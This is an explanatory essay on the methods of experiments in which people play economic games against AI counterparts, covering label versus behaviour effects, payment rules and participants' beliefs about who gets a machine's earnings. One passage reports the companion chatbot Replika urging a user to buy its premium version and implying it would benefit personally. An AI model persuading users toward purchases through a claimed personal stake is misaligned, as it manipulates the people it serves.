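# Methodological standards for experiments that pair people with AI counterparts

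## What is an experiment that pairs people with machines, and what can go wrong in it?

Economists and psychologists often measure generosity, trust and cooperation by having people play short games for money. In a growing number of these experiments, the other player, or counterpart, is a computer program, a robot or a language model. Sometimes the counterpart is a person whom the researchers present as a machine. Typically, some participants face a machine and others face a person in the same game, and the researchers compare what the two groups do. Researchers often find a machine penalty, meaning that people give less to a counterpart they take to be a machine, or cooperate with it less. How much confidence that result deserves depends on how the researchers set up the game, described the counterpart and paid the players.

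### The games

Five games recur in this literature. *Economic Games* (Thielmann, Böhm and colleagues, 2021), a guide for researchers, gives the rules of each. Here are the rules with small sums filled in.

- In the dictator game, one player receives 10 units of money and decides how many to give to a second player, who has no say. Giving 3 leaves the dictator with 7 and the receiver with 3.
- The ultimatum game adds a veto. One player proposes a split of 10 units, say 7 and 3, and the other accepts or rejects it. A rejection leaves both with nothing.
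- In the trust game, both players start with 10 units and the first may send some to the second. The researcher triples whatever the first player sends, and the second player decides how much to send back. If the first sends 4, the second receives 12, and if 5 of those come back the players finish with 11 and 17.
- In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each earns 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and leaves the cooperator with 0. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, yet both do better if both cooperate.
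- The public goods game poses the same problem to a group. Each of four people has 10 units and decides how many to put into a common pot, which the researcher doubles and divides equally. A unit in the pot returns only half a unit to the person who put it there, but if everyone contributes everything, each ends with 20.

A player who cared only about their own money would give nothing as a dictator, defect in the dilemma and keep all 10 units out of the pot. Real players are more generous. In the meta-analyses that Thielmann and colleagues draw on, dictators give about 30% of their money on average, ultimatum proposers offer about 40%, and first players in the trust game send about half and get back about 37% of the tripled sum.

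Researchers often interpret such choices as evidence of social preferences, a willingness to give up money because of what another player receives or has done. This interpretation is safer in some games than in others. An ultimatum proposer may offer 4 units for fear of rejection, and someone who sends money in the trust game may simply hope for a profit. Neither motive applies in the dictator game, because the receiver cannot respond.

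### How a session runs

Croson (2005), in *The Method of Experimental Economics*, describes the routine in a university laboratory. The experimenter reads the instructions aloud while participants follow on their own copies. This reassures participants that they all have the same instructions, and it means that everyone knows the rules and knows that everyone else knows them, as game theory usually assumes. Participants then take a quiz on what they and their counterparts would earn from various choices, while assistants walk round correcting mistakes. Croson prefers a quiz to worked examples because participants may take an example as a hint about what the experimenter wants. If researchers use examples, she suggests numbers far outside the possible range, such as allocating 5,000 tokens when each person has 20.

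Participants then make their decisions and collect their cash earnings in private, because many of the theories being tested assume that people do not compare earnings.

Participants' earnings have to depend on their choices. Economic theory predicts what people do when a choice has consequences, so Croson regards a flat fee or a hypothetical question as a poor test of it. Thielmann and colleagues make a related point about honesty, which is that anyone can claim to be generous on a questionnaire, but looking generous in a paid game means giving up money. To limit the cost, researchers often have participants play many rounds and pay them for only one, drawn at random at the end. This also helps because participants who see their winnings accumulate may start to take more risks.

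Much of this work has moved online, where experimenters can't watch participants in person. For *Opposite effects of human and optimising-machine labels on escalation*, a study of bidding against people and AI agents, Ferraz and Houf (2026) recruited 1,395 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants. The participants consented, read the rules with worked examples, and had to answer questions about the scoring correctly before they could start. A CAPTCHA and hidden trap questions screened out automated respondents. Each participant then played 30 rounds of an auction against a single opponent. Everyone received a fixed £2.10, plus a penny for every 5 points of a positive final balance, and the median participant finished in 17 minutes. At the end, participants guessed whether they had faced a person or an AI, and earned 15 pence if they were right.

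The last step is the debriefing, in which researchers explain what the study was about. It matters most when they have told participants something false. Experimental economists forbid this, but psychologists often accept it. Croson, who does not deceive her participants, offers a written summary to anyone who signs up for one.

### Random assignment and validity

If participants could choose their counterpart, those who picked the machine might be more comfortable with computers, younger, or in more of a hurry than the rest, and any of those traits could explain a difference in generosity between the groups. Random assignment leaves the choice to chance. In a large enough sample, the two groups will be alike on average in every respect, including those nobody thought to measure, so a gap in behaviour too big to be luck must come from something the researchers did differently.

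Practice is often a little looser than this. Ferraz and Houf ran each version of their study as a separate session on Prolific, with identical listings and pay, so the session a person joined determined which version they got. Participants could not see which version they were joining, but Ferraz and Houf acknowledge that other differences between sessions could in principle have affected the results.

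Methodologists separate three questions about any such finding. Internal validity concerns whether the thing the researchers varied caused the difference, rather than something else. Construct validity concerns whether the set-up captures the idea that the researchers name when they report the result. For example, researchers may establish that one sentence on a screen lowered giving and still be wrong to describe the result as people's attitude to machines. External validity concerns whether the result would hold for other people, other sums of money and situations outside the experiment.

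Random assignment ensures that the groups differ because of what the researchers gave them, but it doesn't show which part of the treatment mattered.

### From instrument to object of study

For most of their history, computer players were a piece of equipment. March (2019), in *The Behavioral Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed 90 economic experiments with such players over five decades; a journal version, *Strategic interactions between humans and artificial intelligence*, followed in 2021. A human opponent is unpredictable, and a researcher who wants to know how one person reasons would often rather fix what that person is reacting to. March sorts the reasons for using a program into five groups:

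- reducing noise, as when economists who study how sellers set prices replace the buyers with programs that buy at any price below what the good is worth to them;
- bringing in a type of player that a theory assumes but that recruitment cannot guarantee, such as one who cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move;
- removing doubt about what the counterpart will do;
- excluding social preferences;
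- studying how people deal with computers for its own sake, which only a minority of the 90 set out to do.

Some experiments pair people with programs to exclude social preferences. Houser and Kurzban (2002) had participants play a public goods game with programs that replayed the choices of earlier players. They reasoned that a program has no feelings to hurt and no use for money, so anything people still contributed must come from confusion about the rules. In the studies that followed, people contributed about 50% less when they shared the pot with programs than in the ordinary game, and researchers concluded that confusion explains roughly half of the giving there. That conclusion holds only if participants think that nobody gains from what the programs earn.

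March concludes from 90 studies that people generally act more selfishly and more rationally when they face computers, and that they often learn to exploit the computers. This evidence on the machine penalty is useful but indirect. Only 54 of the studies compared play with and without computer players. March also left out papers that deceived participants, so his conclusions come almost entirely from people who knew they were facing a program. Most of the studies also explained in detail how the program would play. He notes that this control reduces external validity, since few people outside a laboratory receive a full account of the algorithm they are dealing with.

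In newer work, the machine itself is under study. Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, ran nine experiments in which people played four classic games and a new one with either a human or an AI agent, and found that people were less inclined to cooperate with the AI. Chugunova and Sele (2022), in *We and It*, reviewed 138 experiments on how people deal with automated agents, in games and elsewhere. Researchers have since used language models in such games. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes an experiment in which Dvorak and colleagues told some participants that the second player was GPT, which reduced trust, cooperation and fairness.

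These studies use the word "AI" for very different things. Alekseev and Strobel (2026), in *A taxonomy of AI experiments*, sort them into four types. In a conceptual experiment, the AI is only a label with no working system behind it. A stylised experiment uses a program written for the study. A quasi-natural experiment brings a real product, such as ChatGPT, into a controlled setting, and a natural experiment observes a real product where people already use it. They do not rank the types. Using only a label takes few resources and lets researchers study situations nobody could build. A real product is more realistic, but researchers have less control over how it behaves.

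When a program stands in for a buyer in a pricing experiment, its description is part of the setup, and a careful researcher explains it until everyone understands. When the experiment studies how people treat machines, the description matters far more, because it is often what differs between the groups. It also tends to be short, so participants fill in the rest for themselves.

### A dictator game with "an AI"

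Suppose that 200 people each receive 10 units, worth 10 pence apiece, and decide how many to give away. A random half read on screen that the receiver is "another participant", and the other half read that it is "an AI". The first group gives 3 units on average and the second gives 2, and the researchers report a machine penalty of 1 unit. The receiver never acts, so the gap must come from the description or from how people interpreted it.

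The description of the counterpart may be false. A receiver in a dictator game does nothing, so the researchers could run this study without any AI. Some researchers do claim that a machine is involved when none is. In the experiment behind *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), participants read that artificial agents held or controlled some of the positions, but every player was human. The researchers did not lie about the payment rule and debriefed everyone fully afterwards, but a debriefing cannot change what people believed when they made their decisions.

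Suppose that only half of the second group in the invented game believes its partner is an AI. If the doubters give 3 units, as they would to a person, the believers must give 1 for the average to be 2, and the true penalty is twice the one the researchers report. If the doubters suspect a trick and give nothing, the believers must give 4, more than people gave to a human. The average of 2 is therefore consistent with either a large penalty or none, and the researchers cannot tell which from the data on giving.

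A program cannot spend money, so the 2 units might go to the researchers or to a human beneficiary, a real person who receives what the machine earns. If the instructions leave this out, each participant has to guess. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* reviewed the instructions in more than 160 studies and found drastic differences in how researchers handle and explain machine earnings. Someone who gives nothing to "an AI" may care less about machines than about people, or may just see no point in handing 20 pence back to a university. The two groups in the invented game therefore differ both in whether the receiver is a machine and in whether anyone gets the money. Random assignment cannot separate the effects of these differences because they occur together. March points out that experimenters have mostly ignored possible generosity towards the experimenter, and cites one public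 goods study, by Yamakawa and Okano (2016), in which contributions rose when some participants collected a program's earnings.

Finally, the stakes, meaning the money a participant can gain or lose through a decision, are small. All 10 units come to £1, and the reported penalty is 10 pence. Sums this small are not unusual online. At Ferraz and Houf's exchange rate, the 100-point prize in each round of their auction was worth 20 pence. Croson suggests that a student will think hard about a problem when the right answer is worth around twenty dollars more than the wrong one, and that a professional may need considerably more. With 30 pence at stake, a participant loses little by acting on a passing feeling about fairness or on whatever the word "AI" brings to mind. If the 10 units were worth £100, the penalty might be larger or it might disappear, and an experiment that pays £1 cannot show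 which.

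## Do people respond to the machine itself or to what they are told about it?

The receiver in a dictator game does nothing, so in the invented study of giving to "an AI" the gap in giving had to come from the description. Most games are harder to interpret. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma the counterpart moves every round, and participants react to its moves as well as to its name. Many experiments pair one group with a person and another with an AI, and tell each group which it is playing. If the second group cooperates less, they may be reluctant to cooperate with machines, or this AI may have played in a way that would also have made them cooperate less with a person.

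The label effect is how much people's behaviour changes when researchers change the description of the counterpart but not its play. The behaviour effect is how much it changes when researchers change the play but not the description. An experiment that only compares people truthfully told they are playing a human with people truthfully told they are playing an AI changes both at once.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) had people play the repeated prisoner's dilemma either with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI language model, or with each other. When participants could chat before every round, they cooperated in 85% of rounds with GPT-5.2, about 8 percentage points more than with another participant. The difference was at the edge of statistical significance, and Anwar and Georgalos report no evidence of a machine penalty. But GPT-5.2 opened with cooperation in at least nine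 out of ten matches and rarely defected first. A partner that reliable could win more cooperation than a person does even if people were somewhat reluctant to cooperate with machines. The gap was there from the first round, before anyone had made a move, but participants had already exchanged messages, so GPT-5.2's writing could have produced it.

### An example with all four combinations

Suppose 400 people play 20 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Half face a person, and half face a program that starts by cooperating and forgives the occasional defection. Within each half, the researchers tell 100 people they are facing a person and 100 that they are facing an AI. The table gives the share of rounds in which each group cooperates.

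| | Faced a person | Faced the program |
|---|---|---|
| Told "a person" | 50% | 65% |
| Told "an AI" | 35% | 50% |

In the table, the AI label lowers cooperation by 15 points whether the counterpart is a person or a program, and the program raises it by 15 points under either label. Researchers who ran only the truthfully labeled groups would find 50% cooperation in both and report that people treat machines and other people alike.

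Researchers can also make the opposite error. Suppose the label has no effect, but the program defects so often that people cooperate with it in only 30% of rounds. The truthful groups now differ by 20 points, and the researchers report a machine penalty, although participants would have cooperated just as little with a person who played that way. The gap between the truthful groups is always the sum of a label effect and a behaviour effect, so researchers can't work out the two effects from the gap alone.

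Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, found that the machine itself and the label "bot" had opposing effects on cooperation. Their 698 participants played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with a person or a learning program. The researchers gave about half of them false information about which it was, so that each kind of partner was presented to some participants as a person and to others as a bot. Participants cooperated slightly more with the program (46%) than with people (41%). But they cooperated less with either partner when told it was a bot, and disclosure lowered cooperation with the program by around ten percentage points.

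Comparing only the two truthful groups would have wrongly suggested that people get used to bots. Cooperation with a known bot started lower than cooperation with a known person, and the two converged over the 50 rounds. They converged because cooperation between people decayed while the program kept cooperation steady, and the gap due to the label lasted to the end.

Even this design doesn't hold the counterpart's play entirely fixed. The program changed strategy when its payoffs fell short of a target, and the target dropped as participants defected. It dropped further with participants who knew they were facing a bot, which made the program less likely to try for mutual cooperation. Some of the label's effect in later rounds may therefore have come through the program's moves. This problem doesn't affect the first round. The label made no significant difference in that round, but it did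 in rounds two and three, after controlling for the counterpart's earlier moves.

The two effects also may not add up as they do in the invented table. Abric and Kahan (1972), in *The effects of representations and behavior in experimental games*, argued that people interpret a partner's behaviour according to their initial idea of that partner. People might see a defection as betrayal if they think a person made it, but as noise if they think a program did. *Oxytocin and vasopressin modulation of prisoner's dilemma strategies* provides some evidence of this. Participants in its placebo group were less inclined to copy a computer's last move than a person's, and more inclined to cooperate with the computer whatever it had done. Perhaps people see no intention behind a computer's defection, and so no reason to retaliate.

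### Expectations and concern

Labelling a counterpart "an AI" can change participants' behaviour because they expect it to play differently or because they care less about what it earns.

In a dictator game, the receiver makes no choice, so the dictator's expectations about the receiver's play cannot matter. Any label effect has to come from how much the dictator wants the receiver to have the money, which depends in turn on who the dictator thinks will end up with it. Dreber, Ellingsen and colleagues (2011) used the game for a similar purpose in *Do People Care about Social Context?* Earlier experiments had found that people play differently when researchers give a game a different name, but usually could not show whether the name changed people's preferences or their beliefs about the other players.

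Choices in a prisoner's dilemma depend both on what participants expect their counterpart to do and on how they feel about exploiting it. Suppose again that the payoffs are 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 and 0 when only one player defects. Suppose also that a participant feels guilty about defecting on a cooperator, and that the guilt is as bad as losing 3 units, so the 5 is worth only 2 to them. If the counterpart cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 3p on average and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p, so this participant cooperates if p is above one half. If they expect people to cooperate 60% of the time and AIs 40% of the time, they will cooperate with a person and defect on an AI, although they would feel equally guilty about exploiting either. Another participant might expect 60% from both but feel this guilt only towards people,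 and researchers would see the same choices.

In repeated games, people also form expectations about whether the counterpart will respond to their moves. Taheri, Rotshtein and Beierholm (2018), in *The effect of attachment and environmental manipulations on cooperative behavior*, had 53 young adults play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with another participant in some blocks and with a computer in others, and told them which at the start of each block. Participants cooperated more with the person. Interviews afterwards suggested that some participants thought they could influence a human partner but not the computer, which they believed was moving at random. The computer actually copied the participant's previous move on 80% of trials and chose randomly on the rest.

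That mistake could reduce cooperation without any change in concern. In this game, defecting earned 20 pence more than cooperating in any single round, whatever the other side did, so defecting every time would have earned the most if the computer's moves had been random. Against a counterpart that copies the last move, steady cooperation earns 30 pence a round, while steady defection loses 10. Participants may also have found it more acceptable to defect on a computer, or the human partners may have played differently from the program, and Taheri and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these three explanations.

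*Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma* also suggests that responsiveness matters. Participants who had no information about how the computer worked cooperated with it about as much as with a person, but defected 16% more against a roulette. The proposed explanation is that they thought the computer, unlike the roulette, could take their earlier choices into account.

Participants don't always expect so little of machines. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, studied a game in which a player's best choice depends on what the others choose. Three players each choose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. Someone who expects the other two to choose 50 should choose about 29. Someone who expects the others to work this out should go lower, and if everyone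 reasons this way without limit, they all choose zero. The 72 students chose 29 on average against two other students and 23 against the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. The share choosing zero rose from 4% to 15%. Of the 11 students who chose zero against the chatbots, 6 said they expected the chatbots to reason their way to zero, and 4 said they expected the chatbots to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize.

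Both chatbots, in early versions (GPT-3.5 and Claude 2), had in fact chosen 50. The students' error did not hurt them, since any number below 50 beats two opponents who both choose 50, and they learned the chatbots' choices only at the end. The size of the shift is less certain, because every student played against people before playing against the chatbots, so some of the drop could reflect practice. Without the one session in which the human version of this game came first, the gap in averages shrinks from 6 to about 4 and is no longer significant. Students still chose zero three times as often against the chatbots, though that difference also falls just short of significance.

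Expectations seem to depend on which machine participants have in mind. "A computer" in a laboratory made some people think of a random device, and named chatbots in 2024 made some think of an expert. The expectations people bring to the word "AI" probably change from one year's experiments to the next.

Researchers can account for participants' expectations by asking about them, as Karpus and colleagues did. Their four classic games each lasted one round, so participants had no record of the AI's play to react to. In the prisoner's dilemma, 49% cooperated with a person and 36% with an AI, while 59% expected a person to cooperate and 52% expected an AI to. The difference in expectations was not significant, but with about 100 people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest one. The more informative result is that, among participants who expected cooperation, 71% cooperated with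 a person and only 54% with an AI.

The trust game run by Karpus and colleagues gives stronger evidence, because the second player moved after learning that the first had cooperated and so had nothing to predict. Of these players, 75% returned a person's cooperation and 34% returned an AI's. In the stag hunt, where cooperating with a cooperator is also the best selfish choice, the gap (86% against 80%) was not significant. They conclude that people trust machines to cooperate about as much as they trust people, but are more willing to exploit machines when they gain from it.

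That suggests the penalty comes from how much people care about their counterpart rather than what they expect it to do, at least in one-shot games with no communication. Labels can also work through expectations. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), contributions in a repeated dilemma depended on whether the researchers called it the "Wall Street" game or the "Community" game, and the difference disappeared once they controlled for players' beliefs. So a study that finds a label effect in a social dilemma but doesn't measure expectations has not shown that people care less about machines.

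### Crossing the label with the opponent

None of the truthful studies above varied the description and the counterpart's play separately. Ferraz and Houf did so with their 1,395 participants, who made up 1,033 pairs, and told none of them anything false. (The title of their paper differs between versions.)

The game was an all-pay auction for a prize of 100 points. Each click raises a player's bid to 5 points above the current highest bid, and either player may click at any time, even when already ahead. The round ends when the player who is behind concedes or does nothing for 10 seconds. Both players pay their own final bid, but only the higher bidder gets the prize. Suppose a player has bid 95 and the opponent 100. Conceding loses 95 points, whereas bidding 105 and winning loses only 5. The opponent then faces the same choice, so the bidding can climb well past the value of the prize.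 The main outcome was each pair's average closing price over 30 rounds. The median pair averaged 50 points, but 14.2% of pairs averaged more than the prize.

Ferraz and Houf trained two AI agents on about 104,000 decisions by 206 pairs of people. One learned to imitate typical play, and the other gave more weight to decisions that had turned out well. Participants read one of nine descriptions and then faced an opponent consistent with it. The table gives the number of pairs in each combination.

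| What participants read | Faced a human | Faced the imitating AI | Faced the optimising AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an opponent" | 49 | 56 | 55 |
| a human | 206 | – | – |
| an AI trained to imitate humans | – | 52 | – |
| an AI trained to play optimally | – | – | 55 |
| even chance: human or imitating AI | 28 | 59 | – |
| even chance: human or optimising AI | 27 | – | 59 |
| even chance: imitating or optimising AI | – | 54 | 55 |
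| even chance: human or AI (no detail) | 52 | 60 | 58 |
| "an AI" (no detail) | – | 55 | 53 |

The empty cells are the combinations that would have required a lie. To estimate the effects despite the gaps, Ferraz and Houf fitted one equation to all 1,033 pairs. Written out in full, it is:

median price = α + β₁(faced imitating AI) + β₂(faced optimising AI) + γ₁(told human) + γ₂(told imitating AI) + γ₃(told optimising AI) + γ₄(told "AI")

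Each bracket equals 1 if it applies to the pair and 0 if it doesn't. A "told" bracket equals 1 if the description named that type as possible, so two of them apply to someone who read "human or AI". α is the median price for pairs of two people who read only "an opponent", because no bracket applies to them. The β terms are behaviour effects and the γ terms are label effects.

The first row of the table shows how the equation estimates β. All three groups read the same words but faced different opponents, so differences between them come from the opponent. The columns show how it estimates γ. In the first column everyone faced a human, so the difference between pairs who read "a human" and pairs who read "an opponent" comes from the description. The equation combines all such comparisons. The empty cells don't matter as long as each label shifts prices by the same amount whichever opponent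 a person faces. The design can't fully test that assumption, because no participant who was certain of facing a human faced an agent.

The estimated median in the reference group was 56.2 points. Because the prize was 100 points, each point is also 1% of its value.

- Naming a human as the certain or possible opponent raised the median price by 6.7% of the prize (95% confidence interval 1.0 to 12.3).
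- Naming an optimising AI lowered it by 8.8% (interval 1.8 to 15.8).
- The imitating-AI description had no detectable effect (+0.3%), and neither did the bare "AI" label (−3.2%, p = 0.28).
- Facing either agent instead of a person lowered the price by 9.3%, whatever the description.

According to the equation, the median price is 62.9 for people who expected a human and faced one, and 38.1 for people who expected the optimising AI and faced it. A conventional study with only those two groups would find a gap of 24.8 points, but could not separate the 15.5 points due to the descriptions from the 9.3 due to the way the agent played.

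Many studies use the bare "AI" label, but the null result for it is weak evidence that the word "AI" makes no difference. The p-value implies a confidence interval from roughly −9 to +3, which includes an effect as large as that of the optimising description. The label was also compared with "an opponent", and most participants guessed afterwards that they had faced a machine, whatever they had read. Studies in this literature usually compare "an AI" with "a human", and the estimates for those two labels differ by about 10 points.

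The behaviour effect changed over the session. In the first round, pairs with an agent closed at a median of about 75 points, against about 47 for two people, but by the third or fourth round they closed lower than the human pairs. Human pairs were also more likely to finish with both players in profit (14.9% against 5.1%), because two people sometimes settled into taking turns at winning cheaply. Only 28 of the 206 pairs in the training data had managed this, so the agents had few examples to learn from. Ferraz and Houf therefore treat the behaviour effect as a finding about these two agents, which ended up playing almost identically, and not about machines in general.

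The design separates the effect of the label from the effect of the counterpart's play, but it doesn't show whether the labels worked by changing participants' expectations of the counterpart or their concern for it. In an exploratory analysis, participants raised their own bid while already ahead 0.6 more times a round under the human label and 0.7 fewer times under the optimising one. The labels had no detectable effect on how often participants answered a rival's bid. People may raise a leading bid to intimidate, and see less point in trying to intimidate an optimiser, but this is speculation, because Ferraz and Houf asked about beliefs only once, after the last round.

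Each description had its own sessions, so the estimated label effects include any differences between sessions. This matters most for the "a human" group, which contains 206 of the 362 human pairs and ran before all the others because the agents had to learn from it. If the people who signed up first bid more aggressively, the estimated effect of the word "human" would include some of that difference.

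The agents were also slower to bid than people (a median of 1.07 seconds versus 0.68). Participants raised their own leading bids more often against the agents, and Ferraz and Houf suggest the extra time may be part of the reason. Agents with different training or timing could change the size or direction of the behaviour effect.

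## What do participants believe about the people behind a machine?

Participants who care about what others earn need to know who receives a machine's earnings, but most researchers do not tell them. *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, by Alicia von Schenk, Victor Klockmann and Nils Köbis, sorts 160 experiments with machine players by what the instructions said about the machine's earnings.

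| What participants read | Experiments |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the earnings | 132 |
| The machine earns the money | 14 |
| An uninvolved person receives it | 7 |
| Nobody receives it | 5 |
| The machine's programmer receives it | 2 |

Only nine of the 160 experiments named a human beneficiary. In 14 experiments the machine "earns" the money, so no person ends up richer, just as when nobody earns it. The idea of a machine earning money sounds odd, but people can make some sense of it. Von Schenk and colleagues cite a survey in which 299 people rated statements about machines and money from 0 to 100. They mostly rejected the claim that machines need or want money (an average of 26), but leaned towards agreeing that a machine can behave as if it wants money when someone programs it that way (65).

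Outside the laboratory, somebody usually receives the money that people pay to a machine. A person who pays for a chatbot subscription is paying the company that runs it, although the chatbot may not make that clear. When von Schenk and colleagues asked Replika, a companion chatbot, whether to buy the premium version, it encouraged the purchase and indicated that it would benefit personally.

### Six descriptions of the receiver

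Von Schenk and colleagues ran an online experiment with 1,198 people in the United States to measure how much the payment rule matters. Of these, 899 made decisions, and the others only received money. Each decision-maker made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a counterpart, one of which was better for the decision-maker. The researchers then paid out one choice at random.

About a third of the decision-makers played as dictators. The rest moved second in a reciprocity game, in which the first player either takes a fixed division or lets the second player choose between two others. Letting the second player choose can be kind or unkind, depending on what the fixed division would have given each player. When the first player was a machine, it was a program trained to imitate the people who had played that role.

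The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of six descriptions. The table shows how often each group chose the more generous division, averaged over both games, and β, an estimate of how much weight people put on the other's earnings when they are earning more than the counterpart.

| Counterpart and payment rule | Generous choices | β |
|---|---|---|
| Another participant | 29.9% | 0.35 |
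| Machine, and an uninvolved participant gets its earnings | 24.3% | 0.24 |
| Machine, and its programmer gets its earnings | 23.5% | 0.25 |
| Machine, no information about its earnings | 14.5% | about 0 |
| Machine, which keeps its earnings | 13.4% | about 0 |
| Machine, and nobody gets its earnings | 9.4% | about 0 |

A researcher who ran the usual study, with one group facing a person and another facing a machine whose earnings go unexplained, would find a machine penalty of about 15 percentage points. Naming a human beneficiary cuts it to about 6 points. So roughly three-fifths of the usual penalty here depends on who participants think gets the money. (The percentages are a safer guide than the paper's standardised effect sizes, which put the drop from 29.9% to 24.3% at 0.07 and the drop to 13.4% at above 1. A gap three times as large should not produce an effect size more than ten times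 as large.)

The remaining 6 points are harder to interpret. The uninvolved participant who received the money was much like the fellow participant in the first row, and only the machine in between was different. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that the machine makes the recipient feel more distant. Alternatively, some participants may have doubted that the recipient existed.

Participants shared about as much when the money went to the programmer, who had done some work, as when it went to someone with no part in the game. The programmer was one of the experimenters and put the money into the research budget. Von Schenk and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Having a machine in the middle may stop people from thinking about who deserves the money, or participants on Prolific may favour one another enough to make up for the programmer's better claim.

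Some participants were generous even when no person benefited, which seems partly to be because people like a larger total, whoever gets it. When sharing did not increase the total and no person stood to benefit, only 3% to 5% shared. Von Schenk and colleagues attribute that sharing to confusion or a wish to look good to the experimenter.

### How much people will pay for an uncertain beneficiary

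The β in the table comes from a standard model of social preferences. Call the decision-maker's own earnings π₁ and the counterpart's π₂. The decision-maker values a division at

u = (1 − w)π₁ + wπ₂

where w is the weight on the counterpart's earnings. The weight is β for someone who is ahead and α for someone who is behind. It shifts by γ if the counterpart has just been kind and by δ if the counterpart has been unkind. A purely selfish person has a weight of zero throughout.

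The estimates of α were close to zero for every counterpart, so people who were behind in earnings would not pay to help any of them. The description of the counterpart mainly changed β and the reciprocity terms. For example, γ was 0.13 with a human counterpart, which means that people rewarded kindness, and about zero when no human benefited.

Suppose someone who is ahead can give up an amount c to raise the counterpart's earnings by £1. The sacrifice lowers the first term by (1 − β)c and raises the second by β. It is worth making as long as β is at least (1 − β)c, so the most this person will give up is

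c = β/(1 − β)

With a β of 0.35, that is 0.35/0.65, or about 54 pence.

Now suppose the counterpart is a machine and the participant thinks there is a probability p that a person gets its earnings. If nobody does, π₂ is effectively zero. The expected value of a division is then

p[(1 − β)π₁ + βπ₂] + (1 − p)(1 − β)π₁ = (1 − β)π₁ + pβπ₂

Repeating the comparison gives a maximum sacrifice of

c = pβ/(1 − β)

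For a participant with a β of 0.35, the amounts are as follows.

| Believed chance that a person gets the money | Most the participant gives up to add £1 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 54p |
| 75% | 40p |
| 50% | 27p |
| 25% | 13p |
| 10% | 5p |
| 0% | 0p |

A small change in belief can change which of two fixed options a participant chooses. If the generous option costs 40 pence for every £1 it gives the counterpart, this participant takes it only when they think the chance is above 74%. Of two people who care equally about others, one who is 80% sure would therefore share and one who is 70% sure would not.

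The formula assumes that participants put the same weight on their own money whether or not there is anyone on the other side. If they instead become purely selfish when nobody gains, the maximum is pβ/(1 − pβ), which at even odds is 21 pence rather than 27. The two versions agree when p is 0 or 1.

In either version, researchers who observe only choices cannot separate p, how likely a participant thinks it is that a human benefits, from β, how much the participant cares about other people. A participant with a β of 0.35 who thinks there is an even chance of a human beneficiary will give up 27 pence, and so will one with a β of 0.21 who is certain there is one.

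Participants' beliefs could explain the penalty that remained when von Schenk and colleagues named a beneficiary. The fall in β from 0.35 to about 0.24 may mean that people care less about someone who is paid through a machine. But participants who cared just as much, and thought there was only a 60% chance that the beneficiary would really get the money, would have made much the same choices.

The same problem affects the labels researchers give to types of people. Von Schenk and colleagues used a statistical model to sort participants into three types, one of which they call "spiteful" because its members prefer to be ahead of others. This type made up 11% of those who faced a person and 55% of those who knew that nobody would get the machine's money. Most of the second group probably had no wish to harm anyone, since there was nobody to harm.

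### Do people believe what suits them?

A participant who wants to keep the money has a reason to believe that nobody would have received it. Von Schenk and colleagues looked for this belief among participants who were told nothing about the machine's earnings. After the game, these participants wrote down what they thought happened to the money, and an assistant who did not know the study's purpose sorted the answers. The most common answer, given by 41.9%, was that nobody got it. Only 3.8% thought the experimenter kept it.

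The researchers then recruited 150 new people, who read the same instructions and answered the same question without playing. Only 18.2% of them thought that nobody got the money, and 21.4% thought the experimenter kept it. Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that people form self-serving beliefs about a machine's earnings.

The comparison supports that conclusion but doesn't settle it. Neither group had any information about the payment, so the difference must come from something else. Having money at stake may explain it, but the first group had also just made 30 choices involving a machine, which may have suggested to them that nobody was there. A different assistant also sorted the second set of answers, but "nobody gets it" is easy to recognise, and the sorting probably doesn't explain a gap this large.

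A bigger problem is that players answered the question after making their decisions. Some may have thought little about the money while playing and settled on "nobody" afterwards to justify their choices. Their answers would still be self-serving, but the belief could not have caused the selfish choices. Asking some participants before they play would help separate the two explanations, although the question itself might make them think harder about who benefits.

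Whatever its cause, the belief makes telling participants nothing about payment a poor neutral condition. Participants who received no information shared about as often (14.5%) as those who read that the machine kept the money (13.4%), and the difference was far from significant. In most of the 160 experiments, therefore, many participants probably saw little reason to be generous.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues found that people cooperate less with a partner described as a bot, but von Schenk and colleagues point out that participants in that study were told nothing about the bot's earnings. Some of the drop in cooperation could come from participants who thought nobody lost money when the bot did. Von Schenk and colleagues suggest that disclosing a human beneficiary might reduce the drop, but their own participants made one-off choices without feedback, so it is unclear whether this would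 work over 50 rounds.

### Beneficiaries in bargaining

People can show concern for a beneficiary by accepting a poor offer in bargaining, as well as by sharing money. In *Ultimatum Bargaining*, Ozkes, Hanaki and colleagues had people play the ultimatum game against a person or an algorithm. The algorithm imitated human play, maximised its own gains, or came with no explanation. Participants generally treated people and all three kinds of algorithm alike, but they were more willing to forgo higher earnings when the algorithm's earnings benefited a person.

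Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, used a longer negotiation over 100 points. The first player makes an offer. If the second player refuses, they make a counteroffer. If the first player refuses the counteroffer, they make a final offer. After one refusal, points are worth 60% of their original value to the first player and 40% to the second, and after two refusals they are worth 36% and 16%. If the second player refuses the final offer, both get nothing.

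The 78 participants, at the University of Osaka, each played ten rounds. One group of 26 bargained with one another. A second group of 26 bargained with the language model GPT-5.4 and knew that its points would not count towards anyone's pay. The last 26 also bargained with GPT-5.4, but each had an even chance of being paid for the points an AI had won against another participant rather than their own points. Any points a participant let the AI have could therefore be paid out to another participant.

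| | Person | AI, nobody benefits | AI, a participant may benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer made by participants | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Share of offers below 50 that participants accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

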